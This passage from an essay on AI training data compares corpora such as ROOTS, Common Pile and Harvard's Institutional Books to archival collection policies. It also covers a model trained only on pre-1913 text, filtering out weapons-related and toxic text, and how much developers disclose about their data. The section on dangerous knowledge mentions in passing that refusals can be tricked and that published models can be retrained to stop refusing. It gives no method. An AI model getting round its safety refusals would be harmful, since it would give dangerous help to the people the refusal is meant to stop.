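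Gururangan and colleagues support Jo and Gebru's call to learn from archives but add that archives have also favoured some people's language, for example by documenting colonisers more fully than the people they colonised. More careful records would make developers' preferences easier for others to find, but would not remove them.

### Corpora with a stated rule

Some teams have started from a principle instead of a web crawl. BigScience, a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries, wanted a large multilingual corpus that reflected values its members had agreed on. The result was ROOTS, a 2022 corpus in 59 languages, which the team used to train a model called BLOOM. Communities contributed some of the sources. Desai and colleagues report that the team documented many of its appraisal decisions and built a tool that let anyone search the text. Its purpose, outside participants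 and recorded reasons made ROOTS more like an archive with a collection policy than the other three corpora in the table.

*The Common Pile v0.1* selected text by its legal status. It included only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. It also rejected several existing collections, including one of YouTube transcripts, because it couldn't be confirmed that the copyright holders had granted the licences. It left out text written by AI models, since it is unclear whether anyone can freely license it. For web pages, the 1,000 largest sites were checked by hand, and only those with an open licence on everything were kept.

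These exclusions are as specific as those in a good collection policy, and the team gives its reasons. The rule skews the corpus because governments, universities and programmers often publish under open terms, while people who write about their hobbies seldom add a licence. Patents are the second-largest source, and personal blogs, tutorials and sports are scarce.

The skew shows up in the models. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on a trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and amount of training on more than half of the tests, including those of academic knowledge and especially programming. It lagged on HellaSwag and on PIQA, another test of everyday common sense. The amount of training mattered more than the choice of text, since a slightly bigger model trained on 36 trillion tokens did better on most tests. The comparison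 with similar models suggests that, at least at this scale, a strict rule about rights need not weaken a model much overall but does weaken it in particular subjects.

An open licence also doesn't mean the author had AI in mind when choosing it. The team calls its approach a first step towards ethical data, not a full solution to the problem of consent. A collection policy for the same corpus could set targets for the missing subjects, and the team could then ask hobbyists for permission instead of waiting for them to choose an open licence.

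*Institutional Books 1.0* draws on books that Harvard's librarians chose for scholars over centuries, limited to those that copyright law allowed the university to release. It contains 983,004 volumes with 242 billion tokens. In the wider scanned collection, 89% of the volumes with a usable date appeared between 1820 and 1920. More than 40% of the text is in English and most of the rest is in other western European languages, with traces of several hundred languages.

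The Harvard team removed little. It listed about 41,000 likely duplicates without deleting them, and it labelled the volumes by topic, language and the accuracy of the scanned text so that users could choose for themselves. This is closer to a catalogue than to a collection policy. A developer can quickly find nineteenth-century law books in German, but the labels don't show which books Harvard's librarians declined to buy.

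### A model that stops at 1913

Most of these books are too old for an ordinary chatbot, but Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) wanted old text for the model they trained in *A Language Model from 1913*. A historian who asks a modern model what people in 1913 expected to happen in Europe will get an answer from a system trained on text about the First World War. Luo and colleagues therefore built a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Harvard's books make up 97.7% of it, and the rest comes from sources such as parliamentary debates and court proceedings.

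A date cutoff was not enough to keep twentieth-century material out of the training data, so Luo and colleagues also removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. To teach the model to answer questions, they used passages from old documents as answers, because answers written by a modern AI would have introduced modern words and ideas.

To test the cut-off, they asked the model about historical events from before and after 1913. The version that did best on this test correctly described, with the year, 6.2% of the earlier events and about 0.1% of the later ones. The second figure is weak evidence that the cut-off worked, because a model that recalls so few events from before 1913 would be unlikely to reveal much about later ones. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both came from volumes in long-running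 series. The cut-off missed these volumes because the catalogue dated them by the year the series began rather than the year they were published.

Luo and colleagues' model, trained on older text, is weak by modern standards. On an easy set of school science questions, it got 43.3% right, against 77.4% for a smaller model trained on modern text. Part of the gap may come from the tests being written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday scenes from the HellaSwag test in older prose, their model's score rose from 36.2% to 40%, while the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54%.

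The model also inherits the outlook of its sources, including the prejudices the Harvard team warns about. Luo and colleagues caution that it may produce text that modern readers find offensive, but they did not measure how often. These prejudices would be a serious fault in a homework helper, but removing them would spoil the model as evidence for a historian, much as tidying up Jenkinson's pension file would have spoiled the file.

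The corpus is partial even as a picture of 1913. It comes from British and American sources, mostly books that a university library kept, so it has little from the many people who never published. Luo and colleagues say that the model reflects one possible worldview from that year. A historian could use it to explore how educated authors wrote about servants, but would learn much less about what the servants thought.

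### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Some developers skew their data for safety. In 2025 several research groups tested models trained without text that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Such models have less dangerous information to give users. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests instead, but people can sometimes trick it into answering, and if the developer publishes the model, people can also retrain it to stop refusing.

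A corpus filtered to remove dangerous text is biased compared with a representative sample of the web, but its makers intend that bias. The harder problem is that filters also remove harmless text. Suppose a corpus has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will remove 9,500 dangerous pages and about 10 million harmless ones. Those harmless pages are only about 1% of the corpus, but they would mostly be about biology, chemistry and medicine, so the model could become noticeably worse at helping a doctor. The remaining 500 dangerous pages might also be enough to teach it something dangerous.

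Experiments with offensive language show a similar trade-off. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) compared 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that filtering for quality or toxicity involves a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output. In an experiment described by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output to particular documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced the toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. A finer method, which targeted about 2% of the tokens during training, cut the toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Archivists make the same distinction when they remove a sensitive folder from a collection instead of refusing the whole collection.

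A safety filter resembles the exclusions in a collection policy, because its makers can say what they are leaving out and why. They can't publish a detailed list of the removed pages, though, because it would help the people the filter is meant to stop find that material. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about maps that link a model's abilities to their sources. Developers could still publish their standard for removing pages, the number removed from each field and the results of tests on ordinary medical questions, just as an archive can publish its policy without its buying plans.

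### How much do developers disclose?

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 models or groups of models that anyone can download against 24 requirements covering the data, processing and computing power behind each model. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The 14 entries whose developers also shared training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work, averaged 16.1. The other 27 averaged 5.2.

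Documentation doesn't reliably improve as developers gain experience. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases in ten families of models and found that the documentation score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave the share of each, but it provided no equivalent list for later versions. Its account of how it processed the data became fuller again with Llama 3.1, so readers could learn more about how Meta cleaned the text than about where the text came from.

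Developers reported size most often. Thirty-seven of the 41 entries gave the amount of training data, but only three met the requirement on subject matter and two the one on languages. These are strict yes-or-no requirements, so some of the other entries had partial information. Islam and Zaman used an AI model for the first round of coding, then both checked every entry. The sample leaves out models not released for download, including the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't show how much those companies disclose.

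Of the 27 entries with less open documentation, 14 explained why the data was processed. This is roughly like an archive that lists how many boxes it holds but not their subjects, and only sometimes explains why it removed material.

Besides its rules on high-risk systems in Article 10, the EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. In it, developers describe their main kinds of sources, including large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, and give some account of how they dealt with copyright and illegal content.

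A completed template would fill several of the gaps that Islam and Zaman found, but like a datasheet, it falls short of a collection policy. A newspaper could learn from the summary that its articles were in the corpus, but a speaker of African American English could not learn how many pages a filter had removed or what the developer had meant by quality. The developer could publish the wording of its standard and the share of each kind of text that the standard excluded without revealing any trade secret of much value.
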